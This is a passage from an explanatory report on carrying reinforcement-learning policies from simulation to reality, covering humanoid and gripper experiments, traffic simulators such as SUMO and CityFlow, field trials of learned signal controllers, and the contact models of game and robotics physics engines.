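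A student that only copies its teacher can be no better than the teacher. It may also fail to learn how to gather information, because the teacher never needs to. In the example of the slippery floor, a teacher that receives the friction as an input would set off at the right speed, and a student that copied it would never learn to test the floor first. Some teams therefore combine copying with reinforcement learning, so that the student also learns from its own results.

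A one-stage alternative gives the extra information only to the critic, the network that predicts the return during training. In FALCON, an example in lecture slides from Stanford (2026), a humanoid's policy receives its current sensor readings and four earlier ones. The critic also receives the robot's speed and the forces on its hands. Swift's critic similarly received the drone's exact position and speed.

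*Rapid motor adaptation* (RMA) builds on the teacher-student idea. In simulation, a network compresses the hidden properties, such as load and friction, into a short list of numbers z, and the walking policy learns to use z. A second network then learns to estimate z from the recent history of observations and actions. On the real robot, this estimate changes as the robot moves from grass to gravel or picks up a load, and the policy adjusts its gait. The networks' weights stay fixed, so the robot can adapt only to conditions like those it met in training.

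Engineers can also estimate physical quantities such as the payload directly while the robot moves, or let the policy keep learning after deployment. Continued learning could handle changes that nobody simulated, but Bao and colleagues warn that the policy may forget old skills and that it is hard to verify the safety of a controller that keeps changing.

### A humanoid on a gym mat

Cha and colleagues tested the limits of domain randomization on TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. They argue from the equations of motion that if a simulated robot's legs are 10% heavier than its model assumes, it moves as though the original robot had extra torque acting on its joints. The same holds for friction, damping and the other parameters that engineers randomize. Domain randomization is therefore equivalent to adding random torques, but only torques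 that the simulator's formulas can produce. For example, if the simulator has no springs in its joints, randomizing the masses over any range will not produce the effect of a spring.

They compared three ways of training, each with PPO on 4,096 simulated robots. The first was ordinary domain randomization, which varied friction and mass by up to 40%, motor strength by up to 20% and the centre of mass by up to 3 centimetres, and shoved the robot. The second added random torques to the joints. The third, their own method, used a small neural network to compute extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres from the robot's current state. This network was never trained and received new random weights in every episode, so the policy had to cope with a different unknown disturbance each time. All three methods also randomized the delay of commands by up to 10 milliseconds.

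| Training method | Success in simulation | Success with ranges 10% wider | Speed with springy joints, of 0.8 m/s commanded | Real gym mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% | 0.00 m/s | All policies fell |
| Random torques | 82.3% | 77.9% | 0.06 m/s | Some succeeded |
| Random networks | 99.7% | 98.4% | 0.36 m/s | All succeeded |

On an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, policies from all three methods walked on the real robot without further training and followed commands about equally well. They differed on a gym mat 6 centimetres thick, which gave way under the robot's feet. None of the policies had trained on soft ground.

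The comparison is weakened by the fact that Cha and colleagues were testing their own method, with only a few training runs for each method. In one simulated test, the policy trained with ordinary domain randomization reached only 0.42 metres per second when commanded to move at 0.8, even before any change to the robot, so a better-tuned version might have done better. Still, the result on the mat supports their main point. Widening the ranges prepares a policy for more of the conditions the simulator can represent, and the simulator could not represent the mat.

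### Why walking transfers more readily than handling

Humanoids and four-legged robots now often walk in the real world without any real training data. For example, Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows ten humanoids walking with the same policy. Figure, which makes the robots, used domain randomization and a control loop that measures and corrects the torque at each joint about a thousand times a second. Figure doesn't report fall rates. Policies for moving objects with a hand or gripper have been harder to transfer, especially when success depends on precise contact.

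The difference comes partly from what the simulator has to model accurately. A walking robot touches the world mainly with its feet, whose shape and material engineers know exactly. Much of its motion depends on its own mass and motors, which engineers can measure once and use the values everywhere. A gripper meets new objects of unknown weight, shape and friction, and its task depends on how they slide and tilt in its grip.

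Walking also leaves more room for error than grasping does. A foot that lands a centimetre off usually does little harm, and the next step can correct it. A gripper that closes a centimetre off may miss the object or knock it over, and often cannot try again. In terms of the simulation lemma, small errors in a gripper's position are more likely to lead to states of very different value. Many handling tasks also need cameras, which add a perception gap, whereas a robot can walk on moderate ground using only its joint and motion sensors. The gym mat example shows that walking loses its advantage when the ground behaves in an unfamiliar way.

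One remedy is to change the robot's hardware. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) trained a policy in simulation to pick up and lift objects with a rigid gripper, using domain randomization and gradually harder tasks. The same policy then ran on a real robot with either a rigid gripper or a compliant one, which gives way under force. The table stood 6 millimetres too high to mimic an error in the robot's information.

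| Table 6 mm too high | Rigid gripper | Compliant gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a lift | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Attempts with a safety stop | 53.3% | 16.7% |

When a rigid gripper comes down on a table that is higher than expected, the force rises abruptly and the robot's safety system can halt it. A compliant gripper bends and can continue. The percentages would fit 30 attempts with each gripper, with 11 lifts for the rigid one and 19 for the compliant one. Chance could explain part of that difference, but it is less likely to explain the fall from 16 safety stops to 5. Hughes found that compliance usually, but not always, improved results under other changes and with unfamiliar objects. Even with the compliant gripper, more than a third of the attempts failed when the table was 6 millimetres too high.

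Aljalbout and colleagues describe other choices that narrow the gap before training starts. Depth images are easier to simulate well than colour images. Slow movements are less sensitive to delays and to errors in mass. Reward penalties for large or abrupt commands discourage the jerky motions that real motors carry out worst.

### Reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes

Building an accurate simulation by hand for every kitchen or factory bench would take too long. *Real-to-sim* reconstruction instead creates the simulation from recordings of the real place. Software combines photographs from several angles into a three-dimensional model, or estimates an object's full shape from a single image. Other programs infer which parts move, such as a drawer or a hinged door, and a rendering method produces realistic views from new camera positions. A policy can then train in the simulated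 copy before being used in the real place.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), Vedder argues that robots will become reliable by following the path of language models, which first learned to imitate huge amounts of text and then improved through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes. Imitation teaches a model to produce plausible actions without testing what causes success. In Vedder's account, language models trained only by imitation made confident errors and then treated those errors as evidence, and reinforcement learning removed most of this behaviour because it rewarded only results.

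Robot models trained by imitation are also unreliable, and the usual remedy is for people to supply corrections and add them to the training data. Vedder thinks people can't feasibly do this for every new task until the robot is dependable. That leaves reinforcement learning, and he has "a high degree of confidence" that the winning approach will go from reality to a traditional simulator and back. He means a simulator with explicit physics rather than a network that predicts what happens next. MicroAGI's work on cable swapping with GR00T 2 fits this pattern.

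The analogy with language models is imperfect because a robot's simulator only approximates the real task. When a language model practises mathematics or programming, a program can check the answer directly, so success in training is success at the real task. In a simulator, reinforcement learning will produce policies that exploit the simulator's errors. Vedder's forecast therefore depends on how accurate the reconstructions can become.

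World Labs, a company that builds AI models of three-dimensional scenes, took up this approach in July 2026 when it acquired SceniX, a robotics simulation company. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes how engineers record the robot, its surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of a task, such as a two-armed robot packing a box. Software turns these recordings into an interactive simulation. The team then runs the same sequence of actions in the simulation and in the real world to see whether the objects move alike. Finally, the software varies the lighting, clutter, physics and camera position to produce thousands of versions for training.

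World Labs reports that robots learned complex handling tasks without any real training data, worked for hours on real hardware, and ranked in the order that simulated tests had predicted. These are the company's own early results. The claim about training data also needs qualifying, because the reconstruction starts from real demonstrations.

The main objection is that images show what a scene looks like but not how it will respond to touch. A full carton and an empty one can look identical, and a photograph does not show the friction between a cup and a fingertip. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, the moving parts that current software infers from images differ considerably from real ones. World Labs acknowledges that an object's shape, weight and friction may be uncertain, and that cables and packaging deform in ways that simple models do not capture.

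Teams can combine reconstruction with the other methods by rebuilding the scene's geometry from images, which leaves less to randomize, and then varying weight and friction widely. The robot can also measure what the camera misses. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method in which a robot explores the real scene to estimate its important physical parameters, then plans its task in the improved model. This requires some real trials, but far fewer than learning the whole task on the robot.

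Neither measure corrects a fault in the physics engine. PhysX would still have thrown the can out of the basket if the basket had been perfectly reconstructed.

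## What do traffic simulators model, and do their results carry over?

A traffic simulator mainly models how closely drivers follow each other, when they change lanes and how they react to signals. Unlike a robot simulator, it has almost no physics, because its cars should never touch. Driving habits are harder to measure than a robot's mass because they vary with the city, the hour and the weather.

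### Roads, vehicles and signals

Macroscopic simulators treat traffic as a flow. Microscopic simulators move each vehicle separately, which suits reinforcement learning because queues and waiting times depend on individual vehicles. *Purpose in the Machine* (Chen, Carley and colleagues, 2023) describes the two microscopic simulators most relevant here, SUMO and CityFlow. SUMO, first released in 2001, is the one researchers have used most often to train deep reinforcement learning for traffic. CityFlow is newer and faster.

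SUMO stores the road network as a graph, with junctions as nodes and roads as edges. Each edge has one or more lanes. At a junction, *connections* link incoming lanes to outgoing ones. For example, a left-turn lane connects only to the road on the left. A vehicle's *route* is a list of edges. A *flow* produces vehicles with the same route and driver settings at regular or random intervals, such as 600 cars an hour from the north to the east. SUMO can also include buses, cyclists, pedestrians and emergency vehicles.

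In each time step, SUMO computes every vehicle's speed and then its lane changes. A vehicle may change lanes to follow its route or to overtake. It needs a large enough gap in the new lane, and SUMO alerts the vehicles ahead of and behind that gap. The vehicle then moves into the new lane instantly, unless the user switches on a more detailed model of sideways movement. At a red light, the vehicle's speed is set so that it can stop at the line. The lights normally run through a stored list of phases, but a learned controller chooses the phases instead.

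### The Krauss car-following rule

SUMO and CityFlow both use modified versions of a rule that Stefan Krauss published in 1998. Under this rule, each driver goes as fast as possible while still being able to stop if the car ahead brakes.

Let v be the follower's speed, v_l the leader's speed and g the gap between them, beyond the small distance that drivers keep even when standing. The follower reacts after a time τ, and both cars brake at a rate b. The leader needs v_l²/(2b) metres to stop. The follower covers vτ metres before braking and v²/(2b) metres while braking. They don't collide if

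vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ g + v_l²/(2b)

The highest speed that satisfies this is

v_safe = −bτ + √(b²τ² + v_l² + 2bg)

SUMO sets the car's next speed to the lowest of v_safe, the speed limit, and the speed the car can reach at its maximum acceleration a. It then subtracts a small random amount to imitate imperfect driving.

The basic settings of the Sim2Signal benchmark are τ = 1 second, b = 4.5 m/s², a = 2.6 m/s² and a speed limit of 13.39 m/s, with one-second steps. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, 12 metres behind a car doing 5 m/s. Accelerating would take it to 12.6 m/s, but the safe speed is −4.5 + √(20.25 + 25 + 108), or 7.9 m/s, so the driver slows to that. With SUMO's default randomness, the new speed could be up to 1.3 m/s lower. If the leader now brakes as hard as it can, the follower slows to 3.4, 1.1 and 0.1 m/s over the next three seconds and stops just behind the leader.

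The settings also determine how many cars get through a green light. At 13.39 m/s with these values, each car takes up about 18 metres of road, including the gap to the next car, so a lane can carry at most about 2,650 cars an hour. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and slightly longer cars and standing gaps, as in Sim2Signal's setting for lightly loaded vehicles, the maximum is about 1,750, a third less. American traffic engineers commonly assume about 1,900 for a lane with a constant green light. The basic settings have no start-up delay, so the first driver moves off the instant the light changes. Al Rafi and colleagues chose them to make SUMO match CityFlow rather than a real road.

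### Why simulated cars do not crash

A driver who obeys the Krauss rule cannot hit the car ahead, as long as that car brakes no harder than the rule assumes. Al Rafi and colleagues describe SUMO's traffic as "collision-free by construction". When two vehicles come into conflict at a junction, SUMO makes one of them stop abruptly.

A paper that reports no collisions under its learned controller has therefore shown almost nothing about safety, because a badly designed signal plan could also produce zero collisions. Real crashes often happen because drivers look away, misjudge a speed or run a red light, and the basic model includes none of this. SUMO has settings that make some drivers ignore the rules, but the number of crashes then depends on the parameter values the user chose.

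Researchers can count near-crashes instead. Al Rafi and colleagues use the *time to collision*, the gap between two cars divided by the difference in their speeds, and count a conflict when it falls below 1.5 seconds. In the example above, the bumpers are 12.5 metres apart and the speeds differ by 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 2.5 seconds, which doesn't count as a conflict. The measure covers only rear-end conflicts, so it misses a car that turns left across oncoming traffic or enters the intersection late and meets cross traffic. It can help compare two controllers, but it doesn't predict how many accidents either would cause.

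### CityFlow and the commercial simulators

SUMO runs on one processor thread, so it slows down on large road networks. CityFlow, a simulator published in 2019 for training signal controllers, spreads the work over several threads. Its developers reported that it ran more than 20 times faster than SUMO.

CityFlow also models less than SUMO, so it has fewer parameters to set. Its drivers change lanes only to follow their routes, never to overtake. It has no pedestrians, cyclists, special kinds of lane or emission model. Almost everything in it is deterministic, whereas SUMO can draw routes, vehicle types and driving errors at random.

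Consultants and road agencies often use commercial simulators such as Vissim, Aimsun and TransModeler, and some researchers train agents in them. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) used an Aimsun model of a road in Coral Gables, Florida, calibrated with the city's traffic data. In that simulation, the learned controllers cut delay by 4.9% to 19.9%, depending on the time of day, compared with actuated signals, which adjust the green time when detectors register cars. Some groups, including one at Aston University (2022), have built photo-realistic simulators for controllers that learn from camera images.

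### Learned controllers on realistic streets

Until 2021, most teams tested their signal controllers on their own road networks, often tailored to their algorithm, so nobody could say which controller was best. In *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, Ault and Sharon rebuilt the leading controllers in a common SUMO toolkit called RESCO. Its road networks and calibrated traffic come from existing SUMO models of Cologne and Ingolstadt. For each city, the tasks are to control the signals at a single junction, along a corridor and across a downtown region.

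Independent DQN and independent PPO are simple controllers that give each junction its own DQN or PPO agent. The other two controllers coordinate the junctions. MPLight uses one network for all of them and rewards low *pressure*, the difference between the queues entering a junction and the queues beyond it. FMA2C adds manager agents that set goals for the junction agents in their region.

Ault and Sharon first checked their versions on artificial grids like those in the original papers, where the coordinated methods did well. FMA2C cut delay by 44% relative to independent DQN, and MPLight beat max-pressure, a simple rule that gives green to the movements with the greatest pressure, by 11%. The ranking changed on the German streets. The table gives the average delay in seconds per vehicle for each controller's best training episode, averaged over five runs.

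| Task | Independent DQN | Independent PPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, one junction | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Ingolstadt, region | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |
| Cologne, one junction | 26.1 | 55.1 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Cologne, corridor | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne, region | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

PPO has the lowest delay in four tasks when each algorithm is scored by its best episode, but that measure favours algorithms with unstable results, and PPO never converged on two tasks. Over the last ten episodes of training, independent DQN beat every other method on all tasks except the Cologne region. MPLight's 78 seconds in the Ingolstadt region came from episode 64, after which its delay rose above 200 seconds. Ault and Sharon suspect that a single shared network performs poorly on junctions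 of very different shapes. Such variety is common in real cities but missing from an artificial grid, which repeats the same junction.

Ault and Sharon did not tune the algorithms for each task, so tuning might improve the results of the coordinated ones. Even so, an advantage measured on a regular grid did not carry over to a less regular road network in the same simulator.

Policies can fail to carry over between road networks even when the algorithm is sound. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five learned controllers on one simulated grid of 16 junctions and then ran them, without further training, on models of Jinan and Hangzhou. The controllers did worse than traditional methods, but clearly beat them when trained on the network they were tested on. Zou and colleagues were promoting their own controller, which needs no retraining, but the result fits the pattern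 in RESCO.

### How far CityFlow and SUMO disagree

CityFlow's developers checked it against SUMO by comparing average travel times. Ault and Sharon objected that the comparison used simplified grids. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a signal controller learns from the queues and speeds at each moment, which can differ between the simulators even when average travel times agree.

They sent the same vehicles along the same routes through both simulators, with the same fixed-time signals. They varied the car-following model, the drivers' willingness to accept small gaps when changing lanes, and the type of driver, from "aggressive young" to "courteous old". Counting the networks themselves, this gave 300 combinations for each pair of road networks, and they ran each combination nine times. They calculated the root mean squared error between the simulators, which measures the typical difference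 for one vehicle at one moment.

All the differences were statistically significant, but that was nearly guaranteed because this error is zero only if two simulators agree exactly. Their sizes are more informative. They are regression estimates for a reference type of driver, presumably in seconds.

| Road network | Error in travel time | Error in waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid, light traffic | 828 | 780 |
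| Artificial grid, congested | 1,719 | 1,815 |
| Ingolstadt, one junction | 899 | 1,170 |
| Ingolstadt, seven junctions | 2,164 | 2,216 |

An error of 1,719 seconds is nearly 29 minutes, on networks that a car should cross in a few minutes. Errors this large probably come from jams. If a junction locks up in only one simulator, a car can be stuck there when it has already left the network in the other. Driver type also affected the travel-time error, which at the single Ingolstadt junction was about 408 higher with aggressive young drivers than with aggressive middle-aged ones.

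Putting SUMO's version of the Krauss rule into CityFlow generally made no significant difference, so most of the disagreement between the simulators must have other causes. Chen and colleagues list the order of the calculations, the handling of signals, other driver behaviour and SUMO's randomness as possibilities. They had no measurements from real roads, so they can't tell which simulator is more accurate. They suggest, among other things, training in CityFlow, where each step takes little compute, and then continuing in SUMO.

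Sim2Signal reports closer agreement, with average travel times in CityFlow and SUMO differing by only 0.3 to 19 seconds, but these are averages over all vehicles, from calibrated simulators and learned controllers that kept traffic moving. Al Rafi and colleagues also ran an uncalibrated fixed-time controller at their single Hangzhou junction, where the average travel time was 277 seconds in SUMO and 552 in CityFlow. A fixed timer ignores the detectors, so the difference must come from the simulated traffic. The two simulators can agree well when traffic flows and badly when it jams, which is when a better signal controller would be most useful.

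### Breaking one thing at a time

When a controller fails after transfer, it is hard to tell which of the simulator's errors was responsible. Sim2Signal (Al Rafi et al., September 2026) isolates these errors by keeping the training in CityFlow unchanged and altering SUMO, which stands in for the real world, in one respect at a time. Its ten road networks consist of a single junction and a larger network in each of five cities: Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou.

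| Gap | What changes in the "real" environment | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy readings, dead detectors, detectors that cover only 10 to 100 metres, or a mixture | 16 |
| Action: delay | A phase starts 20 to 60 seconds after the controller requests it | 4 |
| Action: phase order | Signal rules forbid some changes of phase or limit their timing | 5 |
| Transition | Drivers move as they would with loaded vehicles, in rain or in snow | 4 |
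| Reward | The city's goals differ from the training reward | 4 |

They tested 18 remedies in these 33 settings, using DQN and PressLight as the basic controllers, for a total of 3,760 runs. Each remedy could use up to 300 simulated hours of traffic, at most 100 of them in the "real" environment.

Every gap made the untreated controllers perform worse, and signal delay had the largest effect. Many real signals display a countdown, so a change takes effect only when the countdown ends. With a 30-second delay and a decision every 10 seconds, three requests are always pending. A controller that responds to a long eastern queue requests green, still detects the queue 10 seconds later and requests green again. These repeated requests may keep the signal green long after the queue has cleared.

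The remedies also worked best against delay. Delayed-Q uses a learned model to predict the queues once all pending requests have taken effect, then chooses a phase for that predicted state. PRLight makes the same kind of prediction in a single step. Both removed most of the damage, even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the true delay was up to 60. Another method trained under the delay but still acted on the current queues, and it recovered little. The controller needs the prediction because the state now includes the pending requests, which it knows exactly, as well as the current queues.

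Forbidden phase changes did much less harm. The best remedy was to train with randomly drawn rules and, at the junction, replace any forbidden choice with the highest-ranked permitted one.

Results for the observation gap were mixed. Reconstruction, a remedy that trains a network to recover the true reading from a corrupted one, had the lowest median gap of the observation methods. The table gives the increase in average travel time, in seconds, for DQN at three single junctions.

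| Junction and fault | No remedy | Domain randomization | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, detectors cover 10 metres | 2,373 | 27 | 12 |
| Bullhead City, heavy noise | 1,167 | 15 | 40 |
| Hangzhou, heavy noise | 207 | 120 | 65 |
| Ingolstadt, moderate noise | 12 | 55 | 22 |

Without a remedy, the short detectors at Bullhead City caused gridlock. The DQN controller's travel time rose from 118 seconds in CityFlow to 2,491 in SUMO, while a fixed timer took 183 seconds and max-pressure took 122. Simple rules can also fail badly. On the three-junction Cologne network, when each detector had a 5% chance of being dead, max-pressure took 1,257 seconds, compared with 169 for the fixed timer and 144 for DQN. An engineer who compares a learned controller with a fixed timer under perfect sensing will miss both failures.

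Ingolstadt's single junction is the least congested of the ten networks, so it had little to gain from a remedy. Several made it worse, as the last row shows. Remedies also did harm on the more congested 16-junction Hangzhou network. With a 20% chance that any detector was dead, the controller there lost 95 seconds without a remedy and at least 172 seconds with any of the six.

Across the benchmark, methods that estimated what had changed generally did better than methods that trained the policy to tolerate or ignore it, with some exceptions. Under heavy noise at Bullhead City, domain randomization beat reconstruction by a wide margin. For changed driving behaviour, fitting the drivers' parameters helped about as much as varying them at random, and basic grounded action transformation recovered almost nothing. Al Rafi and colleagues say the pattern is worth investigating further, which seems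 suitably cautious.

For the reward gap, the controller was never given the city's real goals directly, only a total score after each hour of "real" traffic. Of the three methods, only the one that estimated the weights behind this score helped. The comparison favoured that method, because only it was allowed to keep the original policy when retraining didn't help.

While designing these goals, the team found that a policy could exploit their fairness score, which penalized a controller for letting many more cars through from one direction than from another. A policy that jammed the whole junction scored well because it blocked every direction equally. They added a penalty for waiting, which removed this advantage.

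Sim2Signal's "real" environment is SUMO, another simulator, which limits what its results can establish. Both environments share the same road layout and traffic demand, and neither includes pedestrians. The researchers chose the changes between them and could describe those changes in a few numbers, which probably helps the methods that estimate what changed. On a real road, several things go wrong at once, and some of them may be unanticipated. Each result comes from a single training run. For the remedies, the reported score is the average of the five best versions found during up to 100 test episodes, but a city could not test 100 versions of a controller on its drivers to find the best five.

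### Learned controllers at real junctions

Few learned signal controllers have left the simulator, and in most cases the developers themselves have reported the results.

The best-known trial took place in Lemgo, a town in north-western Germany. In *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021) built a realistic simulation of one junction in the town. They placed a separate logic unit between the policy and the lights to enforce legal and safety rules, whatever the policy's output. Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* quotes the team as saying that it was the first in the world to test deep reinforcement learning for traffic lights under real conditions. The project ended in August 2022 after 30 months, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's press release *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter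 erforscht* (2022).

Lemgo is also one of the few places with both a simulated and a measured figure. carsales' *Clever AI-controlled traffic lights trialled* (2022) reports an expected 10 to 15% improvement in traffic flow, based on computer simulations. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK* reports that travel times fell by around 10% in the field. The measures are not quite the same, but the field result is near the lower end of the forecast. The field result covers a single junction. The institute's next project deals with several connected ones, which matters because a junction that clears its queue faster sends more cars to the next one. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* names this as a limit of its own single-junction results.

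The British company VivaCity tested its controller at junctions in Greater Manchester. Early results from a six-junction trial showed journey times 30% shorter on key routes, according to Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, an article written from the company's perspective. At one junction, VivaCity reports an average of 55 seconds per journey under the existing system (103,525 journeys) and 43 seconds under its own (57,660 journeys).

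In Cambridge, the same company's system managed congestion only as well as the existing one, according to Connecting Cambridgeshire, a public programme. The existing system was MOVA, an established British control system that adjusts its timing to the traffic, and VivaCity's chief executive noted that the engineers had recalibrated it for the comparison. The contrast with Manchester suggests that the size of the gain depends a good deal on how well the old system is tuned. Connecting Cambridgeshire writes only of "machine learning", so this trial is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than the one in Lemgo.

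Zou and colleagues ran the most clearly described comparison. They fine-tuned a small language model with reinforcement learning, first on 3,000 traffic situations with answers checked by human experts, then in simulated traffic. A large Chinese city used the model at ten junctions that serve more than 55,000 drivers a day. For six weeks, the city alternated weekly between the model and its usual, human-made plans, and the team measured queues on weekdays from 4 pm to 7:30 pm. The average queue was 9.3% shorter with the model (31.3, compared with 34.5), and the longest queue was 48.1, compared with 50.3.

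Alternating weeks is sensible because it spreads slow changes in traffic over both systems. But three weeks of each leaves only about 15 weekdays per system, and an unusual week could account for part of a 9% difference. In normal traffic, the model drafted a plan for the next day from a forecast rather than controlling the lights from moment to moment. Officials checked and revised the plan before using it, so the result reflects the work of both the model and the reviewers. Staff time on plans and incidents fell from over two hours to over half an hour, which may be as useful to the city as the shorter queues.

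A learned policy has set variable speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville since March 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, trained it in TransModeler with eight simulated signs and then used it, without retraining, at 67 real ones. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the limits. Safety rules can override the policy, for example to keep the limit close to the actual speed of traffic, but up to 98% of its decisions took effect unchanged. This suggests that the policy behaved sensibly on real data, but the figure does not measure travel times or crashes.

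A junction can also use a simulator without training a policy. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) describes a controller, in use since August 2025, that tracks the road users around it and simulates the traffic up to ten times a second. It tries the permitted signal timings in the simulation and picks the best. Time spent at the junction fell by about 30%. This simulator starts each forecast from the real positions of the cars, so its errors have little time to build up. A simulator used for training has to stay accurate enough for a whole rush hour without being corrected this way.

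## What does a game engine offer beside an established simulator?

A game engine can draw the images a junction controller needs to learn from a roadside camera, whereas SUMO produces lists of vehicles. Game engines also let a team build tasks that no established simulator covers. However, a team that uses one has to do work that an established simulator's maintainers have already done.

### What Unity and Unreal supply

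A team starts building the junction in Unity's *editor*, a graphical workspace where it places roads, lights and cars and sets their properties. Unity's asset store has ready-made models, many of them free. Unity draws the scene from any camera position, and its physics engine moves solid objects, detects collisions, and applies gravity and friction.

The team connects the scene to a learning algorithm through ML-Agents by attaching a script to the traffic signal. The script defines what the agent observes, how its action changes the lights, what earns a reward and how an episode restarts. Unity runs the scene and, at each decision, sends an observation to a separate Python program, which does the learning and returns an action. ML-Agents comes with PPO and SAC, and a wrapper for Gym, a standard interface between environments and algorithms, lets the team use others.

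*A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (Kaup, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) rated Unity and eight other tools on 15 features. Only Unity got the top mark for ease of building both models and environments, but it got the lowest mark for simulating jointed bodies such as robots. The ratings are judgements based on documentation and publications, not measurements. For example, PhysX got the top mark for jointed bodies, although Unity's built-in 3D physics is a version of PhysX.

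The review also found that Unity suits games better than training. A game needs a smooth picture at normal speed, whereas training needs as many simulated steps as possible. When a scene takes too much computation, Unity lengthens the interval between steps. A car at 13.39 m/s moves 0.27 metres in Unity's usual step of 0.02 seconds. In a step of 0.1 seconds, it would move 1.3 metres, and its driver would check the gap ahead a fifth as often. Kaup and colleagues also found it hard to fit a Unity scene into existing Python code. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used Unity for demanding experiments, but with their own tools instead of ML-Agents.

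Even without these problems, Unity needs more computation per decision than SUMO. At 50 steps a second, Unity updates every car 500 times for a 10-second signal decision, compared with 10 times in SUMO.

Unreal offers a similar package and makes its source code available, so a team can change the engine itself. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used this access to build *Unreal-MAP*, a platform for training several agents together, such as two competing teams. Users choose the agents, observations, rewards and maps in Python, and change the agents' bodies and senses in Unreal's visual programming language. To make training faster, the platform can skip rendering, run several copies side by side and speed up simulated time. Hu and colleagues report that an earlier Unreal toolkit, URLT, could not control the speed of simulated time and trained very slowly.

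### What the team has to add

A game engine has no built-in model of driver behaviour, so the team has to program when each simulated car brakes, how long it waits after a green light and whether it enters a junction that it may not be able to leave. The team also has to choose values for these rules, and a value that looks right on screen may be wrong. SUMO comes with such rules, which researchers have studied for decades. It needs calibration too, but its users can start from published settings.

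The team then has to check the result, for example by holding a light at green in front of a long queue and counting the cars that cross. American engineers assume about 1,900 an hour per lane, so a Unity junction that lets through 2,600 would make every green light look more useful than it is. Software tests should confirm that no car vanishes or drives through another. Since nobody else has run a controller in the new simulator, the team also needs to build its own baselines, such as a fixed timer and the max-pressure rule.

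Corsi, Farinelli and Camponogara (*Aquatic Navigation*, 2024) wanted to train underwater vehicles to navigate caves, but found existing underwater simulators hard to connect to reinforcement learning. They chose Unity because it could run without rendering graphics, speed up simulated time and advance in step with the learning program.

Unity does not simulate water in this detail, so they added ZibraAI Liquids, a third-party plug-in that models liquid as particles, and adjusted its settings until the water suited their research. To measure the water's effect, they steered one vehicle along a path without water forces and had a second vehicle repeat the commands in a current. The second vehicle hit the cave walls three times.

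They also had to provide the baseline, so they trained PPO agents from ten random starting points for each set of experiments, compared reward designs and tested the agent in a model of Porth yr Ogof, a real cave in Wales. The agent explored the whole cave without catastrophic collisions, though it still failed in some unusual situations. The cave's shape came from real data, but the water's behaviour came from hand-chosen settings. The simulator is therefore useful for testing algorithms, but it provides weaker evidence about how a real vehicle would cope with a real current.

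### Game physics and robotics physics

Unity's physics is accurate enough to simulate a road junction, where cars should never touch. A robot hand needs far more accurate physics because its whole task consists of contacts.

When two bodies meet, the physics engine has to find a force that keeps them apart. For rigid bodies, the gap g and the contact force f should satisfy

g ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, g · f = 0

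The bodies cannot overlap, surfaces can push but not pull, and a force acts only when the gap is closed. Friction adds a limit. If μ is the friction coefficient, the sideways force, with components f₁ and f₂, must satisfy

√(f₁² + f₂²) ≤ μf

These allowed forces form a cone. Limiting f₁ and f₂ separately to μf takes less computation but would allow 41% too much friction along the diagonal.

Solving all these conditions together for many contacts takes too long, so engines simplify the problem. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), ODE, Bullet and PhysX were built mainly for animation and games, where motion has to look plausible, and often use simplified contact models. MuJoCo and Drake, which come from robotics, can enforce the full friction cone. They turn the contact problem into a convex one, which solvers handle reliably.

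MuJoCo's method has its own drawback, because its contacts are soft. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) notes that bodies can sink into each other during impacts. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) points out that the depth depends on the softness the user chose as well as on the engine. In a survey of 113 methods for robot hands, he found that papers that report this depth measure it in planned poses, not in the trained policy's motion. A policy could therefore be gripping objects by sinking its fingers into them without the paper showing it.

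The engines also represent robots differently. Traditional game physics gives each body six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, and holds the joints together with constraints. An arm with six hinged links takes 36 numbers and 30 constraints. If the solver satisfies the constraints only approximately, the joints come slightly apart. MuJoCo stores only the six joint angles, so this error cannot occur.

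Games also need stability more than accuracy, because a player will forgive a slightly wrong movement but not an object that shoots off the screen. Engines can gain stability by adding artificial damping, which drains energy from moving bodies, or by leaving out forces that are difficult to compute. This can make a policy work poorly on a real robot, whose limbs lose less energy than the simulated ones.

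A simulation is deterministic if the same start and the same actions always produce the same run, which lets an engineer replay a strange episode to find its cause. Kaup and colleagues describe Unity Physics, one of Unity's physics packages, as deterministic. A scene can still be non-deterministic if the step length depends on how busy the computer is. Physics on a GPU can also vary between runs, because parallel calculations may finish in a different order and leave tiny rounding differences, which contacts amplify.

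### Five engines on the same robot

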